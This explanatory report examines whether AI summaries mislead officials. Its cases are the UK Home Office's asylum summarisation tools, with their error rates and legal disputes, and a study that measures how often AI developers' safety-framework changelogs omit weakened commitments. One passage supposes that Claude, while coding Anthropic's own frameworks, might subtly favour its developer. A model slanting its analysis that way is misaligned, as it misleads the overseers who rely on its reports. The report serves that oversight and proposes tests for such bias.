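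The most relevant study is a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. FindATrial's *Using AI to simplify informed consent forms* lists three groups of participants: patients aged 60 or over, medical researchers and their staff, and members and staff of the university's institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people. Board members are true overseers because they can refuse a consent form. They will be given original forms and AI simplifications, some of them as podcasts. But according to PlainTrial, the main outcome is how well the planned 230 participants remember ten key concepts. A board member could remember all ten from a simplified form and still approve a study that they would have rejected after reading the original form.

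A follow-up to the court opinion experiment comes closer in its questions, though not in its readers. *Complexity, Simplification, and Court Approval* (Ash, 2025) is a registered plan to give 1,500 people questions from the American bar exam, which usually describe a dispute and ask how the law would resolve it. For each question, participants would get no summary, a summary in legal language, a plain summary, or a choice of which to read, if any. Their choices could show whether people know when they need the legal version. The researchers planned to finish by the end of July 2026, but no results seem to be public.

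An experiment with real overseers would need few new ideas. A researcher could give half of a group of state officials the text of SB 53's publication duty and the other half an AI simplification, then ask everyone to decide the cases of the misspelt name and the framework on a page that no menu links to, and to estimate the chance that each decision was right. If officials with the simplification got the misspelt name wrong but put their chance of being right at 55%, they would probably look up the Act before writing to the company, whereas at 95% they would send the letter without checking.

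## What has happened where officials work from AI summaries?

The best-documented example is Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, which decides asylum claims. It tested AI summaries in 2024 and found that they saved caseworkers time without any visible effect on the quality of decisions. But specialists had removed the faulty summaries before caseworkers could use them. Since the full rollout in 2026, specialists have checked only a small sample, and more than a fifth of the summaries in it failed. Nobody seems to have published evidence on whether a faulty summary has changed a decision.

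### One tool for interviews and another for policy

A caseworker has to decide whether an applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution. This means examining what the applicant said in interviews and information about the country they left, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group commissioned and published in March 2026. The Home Office has an AI tool for each kind of material.

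Asylum Case Summarisation, the interview tool, condenses asylum interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer. Asylum Policy Search, the policy tool, works like a chatbot. A caseworker asks it a question, and it finds and summarises the relevant parts of the department's country notes, which provide the policy basis for decisions.

Only the policy tool handles the kind of text in which a lost condition changes a rule. Take this invented line from a country note:

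- **Source:** "A person at risk from a local gang can usually move to another city, unless the gang has links to the national police."
- **Summary:** "A person at risk from a local gang can usually move to another city."

A caseworker who had only the summary might refuse someone the note was meant to protect. The Home Office says caseworkers need to open the full note as well, but this protects the applicant only if the caseworker reads as far as the exception.

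The interview tool summarizes people's accounts of what happened to them, not commitments, so it is evidence only about how officials rely on summaries in general. Nearly all the published accuracy figures are for that tool.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) is the official account of the pilots. Each pilot compared caseworkers who had an AI tool with others who worked in the usual way.

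| | Interview tool | Policy tool |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Caseworkers saved the 23 minutes while reviewing transcripts, which was 32% of the time the comparison group spent on this. Caseworkers without the tool must have taken about 72 minutes on average, and those with it about 49. With the policy tool, caseworkers saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

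Technical specialists read every interview summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% because the summaries were inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases without AI. Even after this screening, 23% of users said they were not fully confident in the summaries. That figure seems to come from a survey with 26 responses, so it probably represents six people. In the same survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% said it gave them the right amount of information.

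The evaluation has no comparable error rate for the policy tool. Users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries, and 79% of the 39 people who answered the survey were confident that it represented the country notes accurately. Both figures are users' opinions, and a caseworker who had not read the full note could easily be confident in a summary that left out an exception. The Google trial of simplified texts found that readers' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding.

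### No detected effect on decisions

The Home Office also had reviewers check a sample of decisions from each group, using its normal quality-assurance system. They upheld a similar proportion in both groups, and nobody blamed a tool for any of the rest. The evaluation concludes that the tools appeared neither to improve nor to harm decision quality.

In the pilot, specialists checked every summary the interview tool produced, but the department has since rolled out the tool without that check. This makes the finding hard to apply to the tool as caseworkers use it now. If summaries do harm mainly when they are wrong or incomplete, the specialists removed the cases where harm was most likely.

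There were also too few cases to reveal a moderate effect. The evaluation doesn't state how many decisions the reviewers examined, but suppose they had checked every logged case, 334 with the interview tool and 95 without it. If they had found fault with 10% of the decisions made without the tool, a rise to 15% with it would usually have been too small to distinguish from chance. A real rise of that size would mean one extra poor decision in every 20 claims.

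The evidence about over-reliance came from interviews with users, and the evaluation warns that all its methods depended on self-reporting. None of the eleven people interviewed about the interview tool felt that a summary had influenced their decisions. They could have noticed a summary that pushed them towards a conclusion, but it would be much harder to notice the influence of a fact the summary had left out, particularly if they then read the transcript quickly.

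The Home Office was fairly open about most of these problems. It described the pilots as small, said it had chosen the units because they were available, and recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout and evaluating them again afterwards. Ministers have still relied heavily on the pilots. In *Asylum*, Norris (2026), the minister responsible for asylum, replied to an MP about error rates on 20 April 2026, a week before the interview tool went live. He repeated the figures of 9% and 23% and gave no newer ones.

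### What specialists found after the rollout

All asylum decision-makers have had the policy tool since July 2025 and the interview tool since April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026). The organisation investigated the tools for six months with the help of two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer. Much of what the public knows about the rollout comes from ministers' replies to the MPs and from freedom of information requests.

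*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that specialists inside the Home Office checked 203 interview summaries between April and July. Of these, 139 passed and 45 failed, a failure rate of 22%. Specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 failed again.

That leaves 19 summaries that neither passed nor failed the first check, and Illingworth doesn't explain what happened to them. A summary gets a second review if it fails or if someone flags it. If all 19 were flagged, 64 summaries needed a second review, and the specialists may have had eight left to do when the department replied. This fits the numbers but is only a guess, which the Home Office could confirm or rule out by publishing the full results.

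The failure rate depends on which review counts. If a second review can overturn the first, only the 30 summaries that failed both reviews should count, which is 15% of the sample. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes Open Rights Group's report as giving both rates and describing them as "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%.

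The comparison is weaker than it looks because the specialists used different rules in the pilot and after the rollout. In the pilot, they removed summaries with errors or missing information. After the rollout, they could also fail a summary for not being useful, which might include an accurate but badly organised one. The sample may not have been typical either, since the department has refused to explain how it tests the tools. The figures don't prove that the tool got worse, but they aren't evidence that it improved.

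Most faulty summaries now presumably reach a caseworker. Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked about 0.3% of summaries. It based this estimate on some 70,000 cases over four months, although the interview tool was in full use for only about three of those months. If the checked summaries were typical, between one in seven and one in five of the unchecked ones would also have failed.

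Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth argues that this count is better evidence about the inbox than about the summaries, and he is surely right. If caseworkers had produced only 10,000 decisions with the tool in that time, a failure rate of 15% would mean 1,500 faulty summaries. Either caseworkers rarely noticed the faults or they noticed but had no time to report them, and we can't tell which from the number of reports.

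The tool that summarises policy has had even less checking. In April, Norris told Parliament that specialist testing of it was continuing. Electronic Immigration Network reports that by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had ended. The department has published no error rate for this tool, and the rate it published for the tool that summarises interviews is disputed.

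### A summary can omit the main facts and still pass

The specialists score each interview summary on five criteria, but only two can make it fail. According to a freedom of information reply quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency, which concerns whether its facts are right. A low score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, cannot make it fail by itself.

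An invented case shows how a summary could pass:

- **Interview:** The applicant says that police detained her for a day in 2021 after a protest. They detained her again in 2023, for three weeks, after she gave evidence against an officer.
- **Summary:** "The applicant says that police detained her in 2021 after a protest. She fears further detention if she returns."

Everything in the summary is true, so it would score well for consistency. A caseworker could also learn from it roughly what the claim is about. But it omits the second detention, which is more recent and much longer, and which gives a particular officer a reason to harm her. A specialist could give the summary the lowest score for relevance without changing the result.

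In practice, a specialist might fail a summary with such a large gap because it was not useful, but the published rule neither requires nor forbids this. The pilot's stated rules were stricter, because they listed missing information as a reason for removing a summary.

The current rule therefore enforces faithfulness directly, but it enforces completeness only if a specialist happens to treat it as part of usefulness. This suits AI summaries poorly, because omission is often their most common fault. A department already has relevance scores that would show how often its summaries left out something important, and it could publish them.

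### Is the time saved reading time?

The Home Office's main defence is that a person makes every decision and reads the evidence first. In his answer of 28 April, Norris wrote that decision-makers "are required to read all evidence and case notes" before deciding a claim. He added that the department's regular quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered all the documents. A spokesperson repeated in October that caseworkers cannot use the tools in isolation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article.

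Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved were "minutes of reading the transcript". On this view, the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

The argument is good, but the pilot figures don't settle it. At 300 words a page and 240 words a minute, a person needs just over an hour to read a 50-page transcript once, so the 49 minutes that caseworkers spent with the tool would not be enough. But 50 pages is a long transcript, and the evaluation gives no average length. A caseworker could read a 30-page transcript in less than 40 minutes and still finish within the 49.

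Some of the time saved may also have come from caseworkers reasonably using the summary to remind themselves of a transcript they had already read in full. Caseworkers often return to a case after a gap, and the evaluation says the tool was meant to help them refamiliarise themselves with it. Users described the summary as a refresher. Knowing the outline of a case may also have helped them read the full transcript faster. The pilot recorded only total time, so its data can't show how much of the saving came from skipping pages.

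A caseworker who reads the whole transcript might still be misled by the summary, because reading the transcript is a different task from checking the summary against it. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing written with a researcher at SOAS University of London, notes that the department does not require caseworkers to verify AI text against the original. In the invented case above, a caseworker who began with the summary would expect a claim about a protest. If the second detention came up on page 31, in a confused answer given through an interpreter, the caseworker could easily treat it as a detail. The pilot summaries did not include references to the transcript, which made checking slower.

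Figures for the whole asylum system suggest that the minutes saved in the pilot have not led to faster decisions overall, but they don't resolve the dispute. According to Electronic Immigration Network, Open Rights Group found that average monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision had risen by 29%. WIRED reported that the number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June, while appeals rose sharply. Staffing, new rules and the kinds of claim in the queue all affect these numbers, and a shorter queue leaves fewer claims to decide.

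### The legal opinion and the government's answer

The March 2026 opinion came from lawyers at Cloisters, a set of barristers' chambers. They started from the caseworker's duty to consider all the material facts. Both tools write new text instead of just indexing the existing documents, so they may leave out one of those facts. The lawyers also found too little information about what the Home Office had counted as accurate. For example, the 9% figure does not distinguish between invented facts and missing ones, which call for different safeguards.

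Several legal problems could follow:

- A caseworker who relied on an incomplete summary might fail to take material evidence into account, and an inaccurate summary could lead to a decision based on a material error of fact, as Electronic Immigration Network explains.
- Applicants might lose their right under data protection law to correct inaccurate information about themselves.
- The department might not be meeting its duty to consider how the tools affect different groups of people.
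- Fairness requires the department to tell applicants about the AI and show them what it wrote.

According to Open Rights Group, the opinion concludes that the department's failure to follow the government's own AI Playbook and its wider legal obligations "is likely to be unlawful". The Playbook, published in February 2025, is a set of principles for public bodies that use AI. A campaigning organisation commissioned the opinion, and the people who wrote it had only public information about the tools. A court that heard evidence from the department could reach a different view.

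Ministers have responded mainly by pointing to the caseworker's role. If the caseworker reads all the evidence before making the decision, a mistake in a summary should not matter, because the caseworker will have seen the correct fact in the transcript. Norris wrote that the department does not give claimants details of its processes or tools, and that adding AI had not changed this. According to the Open Rights Group briefing, the Home Office told an MP that it had not followed the Playbook's principles and referred to the pilots. The pilots came before the Playbook, but the full rollout of both tools came after it.

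The answer about disclosure treats an AI summary like any other office software. This is partly reasonable, since nobody expects a department to show applicants a caseworker's private notes. However, applicants may correct the record of their interview, as Illingworth points out, but they can't see or correct the summary made from it. They are also the most likely to notice an omission, because they know what they said.

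An appeal gives a refused applicant only part of this protection. Suppose the woman in the invented case receives a refusal that discusses the protest but not the second detention. She can complain that the decision overlooked the detention, but she can't tell whether the caseworker read about it and thought it unimportant, or missed it because the summary left it out. If she doesn't know that a summary exists, she has no reason to ask for it, and an adviser who sees many such refusals may never connect them with the tool.

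### How much outside overseers can find out

A second oversight problem is that information about the tools is hard to get. On 28 April 2026, Norris told Parliament in one answer that the interview tool had become operational the day before, and in another that it "has not yet been operationalised". Officials may have drafted the answers on different days, but an MP who read only one could have been wrong about whether the tool was in use.

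British departments are supposed to list algorithmic tools like these in a public register. Neither asylum tool is in it, although Illingworth notes that it includes summarising tools used by the courts, prosecutors and school inspectors. The Home Office says that work on its tools began before registration became compulsory, and that it is filling in the records afterwards. It has also refused to publish the prompt that tells the model how to write a summary. Without the prompt, outsiders can't know whether the department asked the model to keep dates, include contradictions or limit the summary's length, all of which would affect what the summary leaves out.

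In *Asylum*, another minister's answer, Tapp (2026) said in April that the department had not decided whether to publish its data protection assessments. Open Rights Group has since obtained them with parts blacked out.

Two official bodies may learn more about the tools. Bot Mutiny reports that the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing next year's inspections, and had already found one tool's effectiveness and reliability to be "varied". The Information Commission, which regulates data protection, is investigating the Home Office's refusal to explain how staff use the tools and what training they received. The Home Office says it will publish updated evaluations.

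Any new evaluation may soon be out of date. Open Rights Group says the tools run on GPT-4o, while WIRED names the older GPT-4, which OpenAI plans to retire in January 2027. A newer model would probably invent fewer facts, but there is much less evidence that it would make fewer omissions. If the department changes the model, it will need to repeat its checks. Scoring summaries for relevance without failing any for a low score would be even less adequate if the new model's remaining errors were mostly omissions.

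### Other public bodies

The Disclosure and Barring Service, which keeps the official lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults, also gives its caseworkers AI summaries. Illingworth (2026) reports in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* that the service attaches a summary to every referral, about 1,200 cases a month. Unlike the Home Office, it has described its system in the public register, but it has not published an accuracy figure. A summary that left out an employer's history of false complaints could help to end someone's career, and one that left out an earlier allegation could put a child at risk.

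In the European Union, the AI Act classes AI tools that help officials examine asylum applications as high-risk, so the human oversight requirements in Article 14 should apply there to a tool like the Home Office's. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Johari, a law lecturer writing for the Refugee Law Initiative.

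Johari also argues that errors in asylum summaries will affect some applicants more than others. Trauma can make testimony fragmentary, and much of it passes through an interpreter. A model may turn it into smooth prose that hides the gaps. This is plausible, and it would matter because caseworkers judge an account partly on its coherence. But nobody has published error rates by language or nationality. The Home Office pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality and had too few cases to test properly for other differences.

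Courts are also deciding how judges should use AI. Salyzyn (2026) reports in *Summarize This?* that the Canadian Judicial Council released updated guidelines in October 2026, a month after several Quebec courts issued their own. A judge who worked from a faulty summary of the arguments would have some protection that an asylum caseworker lacks. Both sides in a lawsuit normally have the full record and a lawyer who knows it well, and the judge usually questions the lawyers before deciding. If the summary had dropped an argument, the lawyer who made that argument would have a good chance of noticing from the judge's questions in time to correct the mistake.

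## Can a reader learn from a summary how AI developers' safety commitments changed?

A reader can learn only part of how safety commitments changed from developers' own accounts of their revisions. In a study of eight revisions to AI developers' safety frameworks, the companies used their changelogs and announcements to clearly identify about 36% of the changes that altered a commitment. They mentioned another 34% vaguely and omitted the remaining 30%. The study did not test AI simplifications, but an AI summary of such an account has the same gaps, because the model can't report a change the developer left out unless it also reads both versions of the framework.

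### How company promises became legal texts

In a frontier safety framework, a developer describes a level of capability that would make a model dangerous (the threshold), promises to test whether a model has reached it (the evaluations), and commits to a response if one has (the consequence). In Meta's first framework, for example, a model reached the high-risk threshold if it gave "significant uplift" towards a catastrophic outcome. If evaluations showed this, Meta would not release the model externally.

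Twelve developers published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, after a 2024 summit on AI in Seoul. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that most such risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

In California, SB 53 lets the state seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A change from "will" to "may" in a framework could therefore decide whether the developer has broken the law.

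AI developers can sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

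Officials and the public may see different texts under the Code. According to the rules reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their framework, and to each update, within five business days of approving it. They must also include a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". For the public, they need only publish a "summarised version", and only so far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. European citizens may therefore have to rely on a company's own summary of its commitments.

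### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu collected the frameworks and the developers' accounts of their revisions, using the Internet Archive for many of the older files. Seven of the twelve developers had published at least two labelled versions, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs, covering 710 commitments. Zhu found a developer's account of the revision for eight of the traced pairs, but none for the other four, which were all xAI's.

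For each commitment in an earlier version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the later one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu then looked for new commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it met any of six criteria, such as adding a threshold or making an obligation stronger or weaker.

Whether a change was material could depend on small differences in wording. Zhu treated a list after "including" as part of the commitment, so dropping an item was material, but treated a list after "for example" as only illustrative. The EU Code similarly defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires. Replacing "including" with "such as" in a summary would look harmless, but it would make every item on the list seem optional.

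Zhu next asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn of each material change. If the account identified the change and its direction, Zhu labelled it announced. If the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without the substance or direction of the change, the label was partly announced. Anything else was silent. Three of Zhu's examples show the difference:

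| Commitment | Earlier wording | Later wording | Developer's account | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's response to a high-risk model | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | quotes both wordings | announced |
| Microsoft's review of its framework | "Every six months" | "At least every twelve months" | "Adjusting the update cadence" | partly announced |
| Anthropic's response if its safeguards fall behind | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" | no mention | silent |

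An AI model that had only Microsoft's changelog might write, "Microsoft adjusted how often it reviews its framework." A check against the changelog would find no error in this sentence, but a board member who read it wouldn't know that Microsoft had halved the minimum number of reviews.

Google DeepMind's framework has a less obvious example. Version 2.0 set a threshold for a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 requires that the model "has been used" in this way and that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In its announcement, DeepMind described its definitions as "sharpened". Zhu counts the change as a partly announced weakening and emphasises the loss of the 2x figure. This is debatable, because "e.g." marks the figure as an illustration, and Zhu's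 own rules exclude illustrations from the commitment. The loss of "can" seems more important. A model that could double the pace of AI research but had not yet been used to do so would have reached the threshold in version 2.0 but apparently not the one in version 3.0.

### The silent revision rate, worked on one revision

Let *M* be the number of material changes in a revision, *P* the number that the developer partly announced and *S* the number that were silent. Zhu defines two rates:

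- strict silent revision rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
- lenient silent revision rate = *S* / *M*

A vague mention counts as no help to the reader in the strict rate and as enough in the lenient rate. The two rates differ by *P* / *M*, the share of changes that the developer mentioned only vaguely.

When Anthropic revised its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, 56 of the 61 commitments that Zhu traced stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new, so *M* is 5. Anthropic published a short entry in its version history, a changelog inside the document, and a redline (a marked-up copy showing every textual difference). The redline marked all five changes, so both rates are 0.

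Someone who read only the two prose accounts would have learned less, because they identified only three of the five changes. The changelog mentioned a fourth, about how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, without giving the direction of the change. Neither account mentioned the fifth, which concerned the comparison that decides when a Risk Report must cover a model used only inside the company. Here *P* is 1 and *S* is 1, so the strict rate is (1 + 1) / 5, or 40%, and the lenient rate is 1 / 5, or 20%.

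Zhu scores redlines as 0 because they show every change, but the reader still has to interpret them. This redline marked 15 passages, six of which were editorial, and Anthropic published nothing that gave the direction of the fourth and fifth changes.

### Most changes were hard to find

The results for the eight revisions with an account were as follows:

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
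|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
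| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The rates depend on how finely the coder divides the text. If a developer announces "stricter security rules" and the coder splits those rules into three commitments, the vague announcement counts against the developer three times instead of once. When Zhu counted whole sections, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

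The rates exclude xAI because it published no account of its four revisions, and this makes the industry look better. Those revisions contained 88 material changes. Counting them as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Some of the announced changes would also be hard for a reader to identify. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 that in some circumstances "we will delete model weights", but dropped this commitment in version 3.0. Zhu counts the removal as announced because Anthropic explained that it was replacing its hardest unilateral commitments with "more realistic" ones. A reader would learn from this that Anthropic had loosened some promises, but could hardly guess that the promise to delete weights was one of them.

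For Naver's row, Zhu had to compare a summary page with the full text of version 2.0, because the 2024 framework is public in English only as a summary. Zhu acknowledges that this overcounts additions, since some commitments that look new may have been in the original but left out of the summary. An overseer who compared last year's summary with this year's full framework could likewise conclude that a company had promised more when it had only published more detail.

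A version number doesn't always identify a single text. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with a changed text under the same number. The first file covered models that would "match or" exceed the most advanced capabilities. The second dropped "match or", so it no longer covered models that would only equal those capabilities. Two accurate summaries of version 1.1 could therefore differ on which models the framework covers.

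### Did the developers hide the weakenings?

Zhu found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. This includes changes that made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%. The 75% figure also excludes 173 new commitments. Including them lowers it to 48%, so "three-quarters of the changes weakened the frameworks" would be a bad summary of the study. Many of the new commitments may matter less than the ones developers removed, but the count doesn't show whether they do.

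Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, though in some the gap was very small. It was widest in the revision from 3.0 to 3.1, where DeepMind clearly announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings.

The gap almost disappears under the lenient standard, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings. Developers were therefore about equally likely to leave out either kind completely, but more likely to describe a weakening vaguely. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to conceal the changes, and suggests that changelog writers may be keener to describe the new measures they worked on. Whatever the reason, someone who reads that a company "refined its safeguard requirements" should not assume that it made them stricter.

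### Giving a reason and listing the changes

The justification that SB 53 requires explains why the developer changed the text, and it can be honest and detailed without telling the reader which commitments are different. Microsoft's changed review schedule could appear in either form:

- **Justification:** "We adjusted our review schedule to align with regulatory obligations."
- **List entry:** "Review of this framework: previously every six months, now at least every twelve months. Weaker."

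The first is close to what Microsoft wrote. Twelve months is also the longest interval the EU Code allows between framework assessments, so the reason is plausible. But a reader wouldn't learn from it that Microsoft used to do more than the Code requires.

A long explanation can still omit most of the material changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and explained at length why the company had given up its unilateral commitment to pause, but it identified only 28 of the 86 material changes. It did not mention that the company had removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had 358 words in six listed items and identified 14 of 27 material changes.

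Zhu concludes that developers should have to list every material change and its direction. The argument is mostly logical, since a complete list would by definition leave no change silent. The statistical evidence is weak. Among only eight accounts, those with more items tended to have lower silent rates (a correlation of −0.58, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), but the correlation shrank to −0.13 after adjusting for the number of changes each account had to cover. Microsoft published six items, which identified only three of its 21 changes.

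The EU Code requires a changelog to explain "how" the framework changed as well as why, which is more than SB 53 requires. Zhu thinks a developer could satisfy this with one line covering a whole group of commitments. Many companies will probably read it that way, though the AI Office could insist on more detail. So far, the legal duties have had no visible effect on how much developers disclose. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made a difference.

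Readers also need to be able to check a list of changes. In the changelog for its separate compliance framework, Anthropic says it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A reader can't tell from this whether the threshold went up or down. Comparing the old and new texts would show which, but Anthropic had withdrawn all three earlier versions from the site that hosts the framework by the time Zhu collected the documents.

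### What Claude could find with both texts

Zhu's study also provides evidence about how well an AI model reads frameworks when it has more than the developer's account. A system built on Anthropic's model, Claude, did the first round of coding using both versions of each framework, a list of candidate sentences, the developer's account and written rules. For each of the 710 commitments, it copied the relevant words from both versions, labelled the change and gave its reasons.

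All the quotations matched the documents, so none of the wording was invented, but a model can quote two passages correctly and still misjudge the difference between them. Zhu therefore reviewed 244 of the rows individually and changed only four labels for what had happened to a commitment. The labels for what the developer had announced were much less reliable. Zhu changed 56 of them, including 46 from "silent" to "partly announced". Claude had often concluded that a developer didn't mention a change when the developer had mentioned it vaguely.

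Zhu later had the model repeat the coding three times, re-examined the 249 rows where any run disagreed with the existing labels, and had new copies of the model code those rows without seeing the earlier answers. These checks changed 43 of the 710 labels for what had happened to a commitment (about 6%) and 125 labels for what the developer had announced. The strict rate changed little, from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The 64% figure is therefore more stable than the 30% figure, which depends heavily on how generously one reads a vague sentence.

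No human coded the documents independently of Zhu, who also designed the rules and had a hypothesis to test. Most of the corrections went against that hypothesis, which is reassuring. But the agreement between different Claude models mainly shows that they apply the rules in the same way. They could all miss something that a lawyer would notice.

Claude was also coding documents from its own developer, Anthropic. It didn't obviously favour them, since 82% and 93% of the changes to existing commitments in Anthropic's two largest revisions were weakenings according to the final labels. It could still have favoured Anthropic in subtler ways, such as by accepting a vague announcement from Anthropic more readily than one from Meta. An independent human coder could check for this with the sheets that Zhu released.

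The model found hundreds of changes that the developers hadn't clearly announced, which is encouraging for overseers, but it worked under unusually good conditions because it was asked a separate question about every commitment. Someone who asks a chatbot "What changed in the new version?" leaves it to choose what to mention, and Zhu did not test that. A researcher could do so by asking several developers' models to summarise the same revision and using the released labels to count the material changes in each summary. The test could also show whether any model left out more when summarising its own developer's framework.

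An AI analysis can also become outdated when the text it describes changes. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) includes Claude Opus 4.1's unedited analysis of the SB 53 bill, written a month before the bill became law. The model listed "large developer" among the bill's defined terms, but the Act's duties apply to a "large frontier developer". The analysis may have been accurate for the bill, but it could mislead someone who uses it as a guide to the Act.

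### Frameworks that are vague to begin with

Even a perfect summary can only be as definite as the framework it describes. Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve developers' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%.

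The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third. The scores are for the 2025 texts and don't cover Anthropic's version 3.0.

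Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which is the finding most relevant to oversight. The frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A summary that repeats a company's promise to keep risks "acceptable" passes the same-decision test, but neither its reader nor a reader of the full framework can tell whether a particular release breaks that promise.

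Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions from DeepMind and xAI, and several of the changes would vanish in an ordinary summary:

| Developer | Earlier wording | Later wording | A summary that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | the safety case "will be updated" | safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" | DeepMind updates its safety cases after release |
| DeepMind | three named councils | "appropriate governance function" | DeepMind has internal bodies that oversee safety |
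| xAI | notify law enforcement "immediately" | "we may notify" | xAI works with law enforcement |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. If users found a new way to misuse a DeepMind model and the company didn't update its safety case, it would probably have broken the earlier commitment but not the later one. The summary in the first row would be slightly wrong about the later version because it presents something DeepMind "may" do as a regular practice. An overseer who relied on that summary might accuse DeepMind of breaking a promise it no longer makes.

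### Why developers want room to manoeuvre

Developers have reasons for flexible wording, some of them good. They are writing rules for models that don't exist yet, and nobody knows which safeguards will work on them. This seems to be why DeepMind describes "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations." A company that committed to one safeguard might later have to choose between breaking its promise and using a method it knew to be worse. But with flexible wording, as Stelling and colleagues point out, outsiders can't judge whether a company is prepared until the danger has arrived.

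Competition is another reason. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Anthropic made a related argument for version 3.0 of its policy, writing that it wanted unilateral commitments "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". Anthropic had earlier promised to pause training if security fell behind a model's capabilities. Under version 3.0, it promises to delay development as needed if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, and only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

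Several frameworks now contain conditions of this kind. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and DeepMind may consider how much risk its model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. Some researchers worry that such clauses will lower standards across the industry, because each company that relaxes its safeguards gives the others grounds to do the same.

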